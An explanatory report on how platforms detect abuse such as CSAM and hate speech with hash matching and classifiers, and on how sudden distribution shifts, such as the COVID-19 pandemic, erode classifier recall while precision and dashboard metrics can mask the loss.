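# Keeping abuse-detection classifiers reliable when offender behaviour changes suddenly

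## How platforms detect abuse

Online platforms use software to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), hate speech, harassment, scams and violent content in what their users post and send. The main tool is the abuse-detection classifier, a model that scores how likely content, accounts or conversations are to break a rule against abuse. Engineers train these models on past abuse that people have labelled, so the models work best when new abuse resembles old abuse.

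That resemblance can end within days. The COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020 changed what people did online and, at the same time, sent many of the platforms' human reviewers home. A new platform or feature gives offenders a place where the operator has little past abuse to train on and may lack signals it relied on elsewhere. Generative tools let offenders produce material that nobody has seen before. In *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, written for Google, Brooks (2026) states that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 182,000 reports involving AI-generated content in 2025.

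### The path of one post

When a user uploads a photograph to a large social network, an early check is usually hash matching, in which software compares the file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes of known abusive files. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes two types of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when the image changes little, so it also finds copies that someone has resized or saved in another format.

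Average hashing is one of the simplest perceptual methods. The software shrinks the image to 8 × 8 pixels, converts it to greyscale and computes the mean brightness of the 64 pixels. It then writes a 1 for every pixel brighter than the mean and a 0 for every other pixel, which gives a 64-bit hash. To check a new file, it counts the positions at which the file's hash differs from each hash on a list of known hashes. The file matches if any of these counts is within a limit set by the operator. A higher limit catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches, since unrelated pictures can have similar or even identical hashes. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed in 2009, follows a related scheme. By Microsoft's description, it converts the image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and assigns a number to each small square.

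Most hash lists come from outside the platforms. NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, keep hashes of CSAM. An industry forum keeps a list for terrorist content, and StopNCII keeps hashes of intimate images that victims want kept offline. In the 2025 survey behind *Driving industry impact*, by the child-safety alliance Tech Coalition, 37 of the alliance's 57 member companies reported using PhotoDNA. In May 2026 the regulator Ofcom recommended hash matching to detect illegal intimate images. Its *Online Safety* (2026), a statement of 16 November, also recommended the technique for terrorism content and widened the range of services that should use it for CSAM.

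Hash matching compares whole images without analysing what they depict. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. Hash matching therefore misses novel material, meaning abusive content that is on no hash list, and platforms need classifiers to find it. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of Tech Coalition members with image classifiers for child abuse rose from 13 to 41, and the number with video classifiers rose from 4 to 32. Only 12 used a classifier for grooming, in which an adult builds up a child's trust in order to abuse them. Ofcom's November statement also recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM.

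If the photograph matches no known image, a classifier gives it a score. At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, one group of engineers builds general models that recognise objects or process text, and another builds narrower models on top of them, such as one that predicts whether a post is hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate system then decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Because this system is separate, engineers can change what the platform does with a given score in minutes, without retraining the model.

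Besides the picture and caption, platforms can use an account's behaviour and other people's responses to it as evidence. Facebook's researchers built a model called *TIES* (2020), short for temporal interaction embeddings, which converts the sequence of interactions around an account or post into numbers that help to separate fake accounts and hateful posts from ordinary ones. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook's AI group, gives the simpler example of a post that has drawn 15 comments of disbelief in its first 1,000 views, which makes it more likely to be a hoax. Companies also pool such evidence. According to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report*, they had shared more than two million signals through the Lantern programme by the end of 2025, including account details, web addresses and indicators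 of behaviour. Reactions take time to build up, so for a post that is seconds old, the system has little beyond the content and the account's history.

The system acts on an item or sends it to a person when the item's score passes a threshold. Platforms commonly set more than one. In the workflow that Halevy and colleagues describe, the system may immediately remove a post that the classifier rates as violating with very high confidence. It sends likely violations to reviewers and may demote them in the meantime so fewer people see them. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's head of integrity, defended the high threshold for automatic removal in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He argued that with a lower one, the company would more often delete posts by people describing or condemning the hate speech aimed at them. Where each threshold should sit depends on how much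 harm each kind of mistake does.

If the photograph scores in the middle, it joins the review queue along with posts that users have reported. Meta orders its queue by how severe the harm could be, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break a rule. Some decisions need only a glance, but others, such as those about bullying, depend on the relationship between the people involved. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, these go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them to specialists. If the reviewers find a violation, the platform removes the post and the user may appeal. Appeals mostly correct wrongful removals, because users have no reason to object when their own abusive posts stay up.

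### Counting the errors

A base case with round numbers illustrates the standard measures. Out of 1,000,000 posts, 0.5% are abusive. The classifier flags 80% of the abusive posts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 1,990 | 993,010 | 995,000 |
| Total | 5,990 | 994,010 | 1,000,000 |

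Recall is the share of abusive items that the classifier flags, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are really abusive, here 4,000 of 5,990, or about 67%. About one flag in three is wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless post in 500, because there are 199 harmless posts for every abusive one. Accuracy is useless here because this classifier labels 99.7% of posts correctly, while one that flagged nothing would reach 99.5%.

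F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. A classifier that flagged every post would have perfect recall and 0.5% precision, and its F1 would be about 0.01.

Published precision figures usually describe a later point in the process. Meta's *Precision* describes a method in which people label a sample of the posts the company has already acted on, and precision is estimated as the share that broke a rule. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To get from 67% to 91% in the base case without losing any true catches, reviewers would have to clear about 1,600 of the 1,990 false flags. Error figures also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*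 (2026) cites an earlier finding that the company had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. The same system can have both that error rate and 91% precision, because nearly all content is harmless and stays up.

Prevalence is the share of all content, or of all views, that is abusive, and the two measures can differ widely. In the base case, 0.5% of posts are abusive. Suppose the platform removes the 4,000 caught posts before anyone sees them and restores the posts it wrongly flagged. Abuse then makes up about 0.1% of views if every remaining post draws the same number, but about 1% if the 1,000 missed posts each draw ten times as many as the others. Large platforms mostly publish the share of views, which Facebook (2019) likened to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in air. The 2026 Meta report gives 0.07–0.08% for adult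 nudity on Facebook and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content, so abuse of any one type is probably rarer than in the base case.

Platforms cannot count prevalence directly, because their systems miss some violations, so they estimate it from samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. Prevalence is the share of views that go to items that break a rule, or ΣCⱼYⱼ / ΣCⱼ, where Cⱼ is the number of views item j received and Yⱼ is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. A random sample would contain very few violations, so Pinterest gives items with more views and higher model scores a greater chance of selection. It then weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance, which cancels the bias. Compared with sampling by views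 alone, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy.

The proactive rate is the share of actioned items that the platform found before a user reported them. It is the easiest of these measures to misread. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Rosen conceded that the figure "doesn't tell us what we are missing". In the base case, the classifier catches 4,000 posts and misses 1,000. If users report 100 of the missed posts and the platform removes those too, the proactive rate is 4,000 / 4,100, or 97.6%. If recall then falls by half, to 40%, while users still report 100 posts, the classifier catches 2,000 and the number of missed posts triples, but the rate only drops to 2,000 / 2,100, or 95.2%. Had reports tripled as well, the rate would have dropped to 87%, a much clearer warning. But reports do not reliably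 keep pace with abuse. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports. The rate can also rise when detection technology has not improved. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the example of a spam attack that spreads one malicious link across 10 million posts. If the platform catches the link before users report it, the proactive rate goes up.

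### Why reviewers matter twice

Reviewers decide the cases that the classifier cannot, and their decisions become training labels for its next version. Meta feeds every reviewer decision back into training. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the same practice at the company and adds that reviewers clear millions of automatically flagged videos each quarter. These corrections are valuable because they are examples of the harmless material that the classifier mistakes for abuse.

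The labels are incomplete, however, because reviewers mostly see posts that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. In the base case they see all 1,990 false flags and perhaps 100 of the 1,000 abusive posts the classifier missed, so the training data contain many of its false alarms but few of its misses. A new form of abuse that scores low and draws few reports can stay out of the training data for a long time.

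Platforms also rely on human reviewers to measure how common abuse is. After Meta changed its reviewer training and review workflows in late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to the change in how reviewers labelled its samples. When a platform loses its reviewers, as several did in 2020, it gets fewer moderation decisions and fresh labels, and it is less able to notice the resulting damage.

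*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that half of Meta's content review was automated by June 2026 and that the company expected the share to grow by the end of the year. Employees have since complained of "skeleton teams" and wrongful removals, especially in languages other than English, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which cites reporting by the Guardian. Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. People still train and evaluate the models, and they make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

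Pinterest's measurement system still needs people, even though a large language model labels its daily sample with an F1 within about 0.5% of that of human reviewers. Policy specialists wrote the reference labels used for that comparison. Because the model's accuracy can slip when the content changes, they have to keep refreshing those labels, and people recheck a random part of each day's sample.

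## The kinds of shift and what each does to a classifier

Sometimes a classifier still separates abuse from harmless posts as well as before when new content appears, and only its thresholds are off, which a platform can fix in minutes. At other times its scores are wrong for the new content, and engineers need newly labelled examples before they can repair it.

### One distribution, split two ways

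Let x stand for everything the classifier can measure about a post, such as its words, its image and the account's history. Let y be the correct label, 1 for abusive and 0 for harmless. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability that a randomly chosen post has the features x and the label y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define distribution shift as any difference in p(x, y) between the training data and the data the classifier meets in use. There are two equivalent ways to split p(x, y):

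p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Here p(x) is the mix of posts, and p(y | x), which the classifier estimates, is the chance that a post with given features is abusive. In the other split, p(y) is prevalence, the share of all content that is abusive, and p(x | y) describes what abusive or harmless posts look like. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that learning from old data would be impossible if nothing carried over to the new data. The main kinds of shift differ in what carries over.

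In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) gives the example of words like "quarantine", which suddenly became common in news coverage during the pandemic. An insult in a comment about quarantine was still an insult, so the right label for each comment had not changed. A classifier that had learned p(y | x) perfectly would need no change, but a real one learns it from limited examples. Where it had few examples, its scores are close to guesses, and it may miss insults or flag harmless complaints.

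In prior shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a scam gang sends three times as many messages of the kind it has always sent. The classifier still catches the same share of scams (its recall) and wrongly flags the same share of harmless messages. Its precision rises because scams now make up a larger share of all messages. The old threshold is probably no longer the best one.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same post should now get a different label. Justen and colleagues give the examples of new hate-speech regulations and a manager's decision to change how strictly moderators restrict comments. Another example is the rise in measured nudity on Instagram after Meta changed its reviewer training. Concept shift also happens when a group adopts a harmless phrase as a slur. The old labels for that phrase are then wrong, and training on more old data reinforces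 the mistake.

Other authors use different names. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) calls any change in p(y | x) real drift and a change in p(x) virtual drift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that defined covariate shift as a change in p(y | x), the opposite of the usual meaning.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term "covariate shift" for problems where the features causally determine the label, and "prior shift" for problems where the label causally determines the features. Abuse detection includes both kinds of problem. A photograph breaks a nudity rule because of what it shows, whereas a scam account sends certain messages because a scammer runs it. The line is debatable, though. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put credit card fraud in the first group, although it resembles the scam example.

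Real shocks rarely involve only one kind of shift. An event may bring both more abuse and a new form of it, so that p(y) and p(x | y) change together. Such combinations are probably common in abuse detection. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set them aside as less common and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve", and they may well be right about the difficulty.

### Sudden changes and changes aimed at the classifier

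Gama and colleagues also sort drift by how it unfolds over time. It can be sudden, as when a factory replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently, or incremental, as when a sensor slowly wears out. A new pattern can also alternate with the old one for a while before replacing it, and old patterns can return, as abuse around elections might. A single odd day is an outlier, and retraining on it would fit the classifier to noise.

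The speed of a shift matters because of label delay, the time between an item appearing and a reliable judgement of it. Suppose labels take two weeks, and a new form of abuse grows steadily over a year to 10,000 posts a day. When the first labels arrive, the platform is receiving about 400 such posts a day. If the same abuse starts abruptly, the platform receives 10,000 a day throughout those two weeks, with no labelled examples to train on.

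Much drift has causes unrelated to the classifier. Most people who began commenting on COVID-19 in 2020 were not trying to get past a filter, and their comments could be easy or hard to score. But offenders who notice that a platform removes their posts have a reason to change whatever gave them away and to repeat what gets through. New abuse is then concentrated in the forms the classifier detects worst, and the abuse may change again after each retraining. Moreno-Torres and colleagues note that such an adversary can cause any kind of shift.

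### Correcting scores when only prevalence changes

Pure prior shift has an exact remedy that needs no retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' theorem, by which p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y). This holds for the training data and for the new data. Because prior shift leaves p(x | y) unchanged, the right-hand sides for the two datasets must be equal. Let s be the classifier's score, read as a probability of abuse, π the prevalence in the training data and π′ the prevalence now. Rearranging, and requiring the probabilities of "abusive" and "harmless" to add up to one, gives the corrected score:

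s′ = s(π′/π) / [s(π′/π) + (1 − s)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

The formula is simpler if the score s is written as odds, s / (1 − s). The correction multiplies the score's odds by the ratio of the new odds of abuse in the population, π′/(1 − π′), to the old odds, π/(1 − π). If prevalence rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, this ratio is about 3.03, and a score of 0.30 becomes 0.56. A platform that acts on scores above 0.5 would now act on a post with that score. It could get the same result by keeping the original scores and lowering its threshold to about 0.25.

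The correction also matters without any shock, because engineers often train on a mix that differs from real traffic. Justen and colleagues, for example, trained their classifiers on equal numbers of rejected and accepted comments from a German newspaper, where moderators had rejected about 6.6% of comments. If a classifier trained on such a half-and-half mix gives a post a score of 0.9, and 0.5% of posts in real traffic are abusive, the corrected probability of abuse is about 4%.

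Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on artificial data, using a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the correction raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. When the classes were close to balanced, it made almost no difference. The correction requires scores that are reasonable estimates of probability and the new prevalence, which the paper also shows how to estimate from unlabelled data.

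The correction fails when abusive posts start to look different. It raises the odds of every post by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the classifier ranks them. If a new kind of abuse scores 0.01, tripling its odds raises the score to only about 0.03, still far below any sensible threshold.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* partly solves this problem. It treats each class as a mixture of subclasses and assumes that only their proportions change. Suppose that 50 of the 5,000 abusive posts per million were already of a new type, and that a shock raises this to 10,000 while the older type stays near 5,000. The right correction multiplies the odds of the new type by about 200 and leaves those of the old type almost unchanged, whereas the simple formula would triple both. The method fails if the training data contained no examples of the new type, because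 there is nothing to reweight. It also cannot correct for concept shift because, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains, the relationship between features and labels has changed in an unknown way.

A platform also has to know which kind of shift it faces, because the correct score depends on it. Under prior shift, the post that scored 0.30 should now score 0.56, but under covariate shift p(y | x) has not changed and 0.30 is still right. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), models built on the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that the two shifts are impossible to tell apart from the data alone under the paper's assumptions, which include having no labels for the new data. Labels for a random sample would distinguish them by showing how often posts that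 score about 0.30 are abusive, but those labels arrive late.

### The base case after a shock

Suppose a shock hits the base-case platform and raises prevalence from 0.5% to 1.5% of its 1,000,000 posts, or from 5,000 abusive posts to 15,000. The classifier still catches 80% of the 5,000 posts of the old type, but only 30% of the 10,000 posts of a new type. It still wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless posts. The table compares this shock with two variants, one in which all the extra abuse is of the old type and one in which the classifier misses the new type completely.

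| | Before | Extra abuse all of old type | The shock | New type missed completely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abusive posts | 5,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Caught | 4,000 | 12,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Missed | 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,990 | 1,970 | 1,970 | 1,970 |
| Precision | 67% | 86% | 78% | 67% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 47% | 27% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

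After the shock, recall falls from 80% to 47%, and the number of abusive posts that stay up grows eightfold. But removals, counted after reviewers clear the false flags, rise from 4,000 to 7,000, and precision rises from about 67% to 78%. A team that watches only removals and precision could reasonably conclude that the classifier is coping well.

Precision rises because prevalence has grown by a larger factor than recall has fallen. Write r for recall, π for prevalence and f for the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags. Then precision is rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]. The term f(1 − π) barely changes, because nearly all posts are harmless both before and after the shock, so precision rises with rπ, the share of all posts that are abusive and caught. Prevalence has tripled while recall has fallen to 58% of its old value, so rπ is 1.75 times what it was. The number of removals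 is rπ multiplied by the number of posts, so both improvements on the dashboard come from the rise in rπ, and neither is independent evidence that detection is working.

A classifier that misses the new type completely is even more worrying. Removals stay at 4,000 and precision at 67%, so the dashboard shows no change while 10,000 new abusive posts stay up.

The proactive rate may not reveal the problem either. If users report only 100 of the missed posts after the shock, it rises from 97.6% in the base case to 98.6%. It falls to about 90% only if users report the new abuse as readily as the old and flag 800 of the 8,000 missed posts. A sample of all content would show the change, since abuse now makes up about 0.8% of the posts left up instead of 0.1%, but people or a reliable model must label it first.

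The shock also makes the classifier harder to repair. Flagged posts rise by half, from 5,990 to 8,970, so reviewers have more to clear just when the platform needs new labels. The new-type posts they see will mostly be the 3,000 that the classifier caught, which are probably the ones most like the old abuse.

### What benchmarks of real-world shift found

In the early 2020s, researchers built public benchmarks to measure how much such changes worsen performance in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in *WILDS*, including tumour images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras. One of them, CivilComments, is close to abuse detection. It holds 448,000 comments on online articles, which the classifier must label as toxic or not. The researchers measured accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention each of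 eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female, and reported the lowest result.

A standard classifier correctly labelled 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in the worst group. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the error of the worst-performing group, raised accuracy in the worst group to 70.0%. On the other nine datasets, the special training methods mostly did no better than standard training and sometimes did much worse.

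CivilComments tests how well a classifier performs on groups that were in the training data but may have been rare there, not how its performance changes over time. The results are still relevant to abrupt drift, because a news event that turns the conversation towards a group the classifier handles poorly could lower average accuracy without any new vocabulary.

Koh and colleagues warn against blaming shift for a whole drop in performance, since the new data may simply be harder. To separate the two effects, researchers can train another model partly on the new data and test both models on the same new examples. In the worked shock, shift explains the 30% recall on the new type only to the extent that a classifier trained on that type would do better. The 36-point gap on CivilComments has no such control. Koh and colleagues also chose datasets with large drops and left out others where shift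 did little harm, such as product and restaurant reviews tested across time.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of time directly, by training models on older data and testing them on newer data. None of its six tasks concerned abuse. Accuracy at sorting news headlines by topic fell from 79.4% to 70.4%, and accuracy at telling male from female pupils in school yearbook photographs fell from 98.0% to 79.5%. The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the results for standard training work out at about 15%. None of the 13 methods tested was consistently better than standard training, though methods that keep updating the model on recent data helped on some tasks, such as sorting scientific papers by field.

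The benchmark covers only gradual change because Yao and colleagues excluded datasets with sudden shifts. One excluded dataset, on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, suggests how much abrupt change can worsen predictions. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72 when the training data included all years but 0.36 when the model was trained on earlier years and tested on later ones.

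*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies shift in a setting closer to moderation. The researchers trained a small language model on earlier comments from the Civil Comments platform and tested it on comments from 2017. The share of comments it flagged fell by only 0.1 percentage points, while the toxic comments it missed rose by 1.2 points as a share of all comments. A monitor that compared the overall text of old and new comments raised no alarm. This resembles the worked shock on a much smaller scale, since recall was still 84.5%. The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the alarm level themselves and set it too high to catch even the far larger shift in their other experiment.

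In one experiment, researchers trained a model on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on DynaHate, a set of examples collected to expose classifiers' mistakes. Recall was 71%, although the researchers had set the threshold to reach 85% on the original kind of data. Accuracy was 55.7%, about what a classifier would score by flagging everything, since roughly 55% of the test posts were toxic. Some of this loss comes from differences between the two collections rather than the deliberate difficulty of the examples. Their sources differ, and so does what they label, because a comment can be toxic without being hate speech.

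## How much text classifiers lose as language changes

Published scores tend to overstate how well text classifiers will work on future posts, because the training and test posts usually cover the same weeks and news stories. Researchers typically take one collection of labelled posts, set aside a random fifth or so for testing, and train the classifier on the rest. A platform, however, applies its classifier to posts written after the training data end.

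A time-ordered split is closer to real use than a random split. The team picks a date, trains on posts from before it and tests on posts from after it. If a classifier scores 0.85 on a random split and 0.70 on a time-ordered one, the random split did not show a loss of roughly 0.15.

### Lessons from malware research

Researchers who study malicious software did much of the work on testing classifiers in time order. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) retested published detectors of malicious Android apps, a field that had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, which is close to estimates for the real market. In tenfold cross-validation, which splits a dataset at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, the detector DREBIN reached an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid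 reached 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

Malicious apps come in families of close variants. A random split puts at least one variant of nearly every family into the training data, so the detector easily recognises the other variants in the test data. In real use, new families appear. Abuse probably has a similar structure, with copied scam messages or hundreds of insults about one news story.

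Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test. Every training item must be older than every test item, as earlier malware researchers had proposed. Malicious and harmless items must come from the same period, because a detector may otherwise learn to tell old apps from new ones. The share of malicious items in the test data must match their real share. For example, after training on 2014 apps that were 90% malicious, the detector MaMaDroid scored 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. Its recall was the same in both tests, and only precision changed.

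The same study introduced a measure called area under time (AUT), which condenses a series of scores into one number:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(xₖ) is the score, such as F1, in test period k, and N is the number of periods. AUT is the average height of the line that joins the scores, so a classifier that stayed perfect would get 1. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector. However, DREBIN was the better choice for the first few months.

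AUT allows fair comparisons, but it is a poor measure of abrupt drift. A classifier with monthly scores of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 has an AUT of 0.60, and so does one that scores 0.75 for three months and then 0.35 for two. For a platform facing a sudden shock, the monthly scores are more useful than AUT.

### German newspaper comments before and during the pandemic

Justen and colleagues applied a time-ordered test to abuse detection across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They used 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators check each comment before publication, so the dataset includes rejected comments that a scrape of the website would miss.

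The researchers trained two classifiers on data sets of equal size. One set contained only comments from before the test period, November 2019 to June 2020. The other, the control, was a random sample from all 20 months, with 32.7% from the test period. They tested both classifiers on the same comments, none of which was in either training set. The table gives the F1 for each month.

| Test month | Pre-pandemic classifier | Control | Gap |
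| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.051 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.085 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.087 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

These scores appear to be averages over rejected and accepted comments, because several are lower than both the precision and the recall for the same month, and an ordinary F1 always lies between the two. They are therefore not comparable with the F1 of 0.73 in the base case.

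Between January and March, the pre-pandemic classifier lost 0.116 and the control lost 0.009. This difference is the clearest sign that the pandemic hurt the pre-pandemic classifier, which had no pandemic comments in its training data. Vocabulary changed very quickly, with "corona" occurring 123 times in the test comments from January and February and 3,019 times in those from March and April.

The control's F1 also fell, from 0.651 in January to 0.572 in June, nearly half the pre-pandemic classifier's drop over the same months. Justen and colleagues suggest that the control was partly out of date, since two-thirds of its training comments came from before the test period. Another possible cause is a change in the mix of rejected and accepted comments, which the researchers balanced across the whole dataset instead of month by month. Such a change can lower F1 even when a classifier separates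 the two kinds of comment as well as before. The control may have done so, since its average recall was 0.659 in January and 0.666 in June.

The gap between the classifiers, about 0.10 in June, is thus a better estimate of the loss caused by old training data than the full fall of 0.168. It is still an imperfect estimate. The control was trained on comments written later than some of those it was tested on, which no platform could do, but only a third of its training data was recent. The AUT, which summarises the monthly scores in one number, is 0.57 for the pre-pandemic classifier and 0.64 for the control.

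In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the data into five blocks of four months, cut each to 5,007 comments, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test block came after the training block, but fell little or not at all when it came before. They think classifiers do better on older comments because news coverage keeps building on old stories, so recent comments still contain much of the older vocabulary.

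### Italian tweets and the falling share of hate

Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *Time of Your Hate*, reported even larger losses over six months. They studied a service that monitors hate speech against immigrants on Italian Twitter. They trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. The F1 of AlBERTo, a neural language model pre-trained on Italian tweets, fell by 0.227, from 0.557 to 0.330. The F1 of a support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary between two classes, fell by 0.284, from 0.540 to 0.256.

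Both classifiers caught a larger share of hateful tweets as the language changed. AlBERTo's recall rose from 53.5% in September to 70.7% in February, and the support vector machine's rose from 60.2% to 68.6%. Precision fell sharply over the same months, while the hateful share of the test tweets dropped from 32.5% to 8.6%.

The fall in the share of hateful tweets (prior shift) alone accounts for nearly all of the F1 that AlBERTo and the support vector machine lost between September and February. AlBERTo's September precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of harmless tweets. If its error rates had stayed the same in February, when only 8.6% of tweets were hateful, its F1 would have been about 0.32, close to the 0.330 that Florio and colleagues measured. The same calculation for the support vector machine gives 0.25, against a measured 0.256.

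These losses still matter, because reviewers would have had to check many more false flags per real case. But new training data may not have been the only remedy, or the cheapest. It is also unclear whether hate became rarer, because Florio and colleagues suspect that the annotators, whose guidelines used examples from earlier years, may have labelled the 2019 tweets inconsistently.

When Florio and colleagues retrained AlBERTo on labelled tweets from September to January, it scored 0.429 in February, compared with 0.330 for the old version. Precision rose from 21.8% to 35.6%, and recall fell from 70.7% to 53.9%. The retrained version flagged about 13% of tweets, compared with 28% for the old one, so much of the gain may have come from learning that hate was now rarer. Adding the tweets from 2015 to 2017 to the recent ones lowered AlBERTo's score to 0.407 but barely changed the support vector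 machine's. Florio and colleagues estimate that training data should be at most six months older than the posts to be scored. Their data cannot really establish such a limit, because they had no tweets from between 2017 and September 2018.

### Five datasets with prevalence held constant

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, kept the abusive share constant, so changes in that share can't affect their results. For each of five datasets in four languages, they compared a random split with a time-ordered one, in which they trained on the oldest 70% of both the abusive and the harmless posts and tested on the newest 15% of each. However, the abusive and harmless test posts can come from different periods, which breaks the second of Pendlebury and colleagues' rules.

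The table shows results for the strongest fine-tuned model on each dataset. F1 is the average over abusive and harmless posts, and recall is for abusive posts only.

| Dataset | Period covered | F1, random | F1, time-ordered | Recall, random | Recall, time-ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 0.876 | 0.747 | 84% | 40% |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 0.921 | 0.914 | 84% | 77% |
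| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 | 64% | 75% |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 | 55% | 42% |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 | 50% | 31% |

Average F1 can hide a serious loss. On the Spanish tweets, it fell by less than 0.01, but the share of abusive posts the classifier missed rose from 45% to 58%. Precision on abusive posts rose from 66% to 84% in the same comparison. On the English tweets about sexism and racism, precision on abusive posts rose from 83% to 88%, while recall more than halved. As in the worked shock, the drop in recall did not show up in the precision figures.

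Jin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how each dataset was collected. The English tweets about sexism and racism came partly from searches for an Australian cooking programme, *My Kitchen Rules*. Most of the abusive tweets about its contestants fell in the newest part of the data, so the classifier had no way to connect the contestants' names with abuse. The Chinese posts came from searches for general terms such as "feminism", and the same topics ran through the whole period. The length of the period does not explain the differences well, since the classifier lost almost nothing on the Chinese dataset, which covers eight years.

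The large English loss may be the most relevant of the five results for abrupt drift, even if it came from an accident of data collection. After a news event, platforms face the same kind of burst of abuse aimed at newly famous people.

Jin and colleagues tested three remedies on English data. One that helped was using a version of the language model RoBERTa already trained on 11 English datasets of hate and toxicity. This version lost 0.129 on the tweets about sexism and racism, compared with 0.169 for ordinary RoBERTa, and scored higher on both splits.

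The second remedy was to delete words tied to particular topics, such as contestants' names, so that the classifier would rely on more general signs of abuse. Depending on which words the researchers removed, the loss shrank from 0.129 to between 0.097 and 0.115. But most of this reduction came from a lower score on the random split. The classifier was hardly any better at detecting abuse in the newer tweets, where F1 was 0.747 without deletion and between 0.721 and 0.750 with it.

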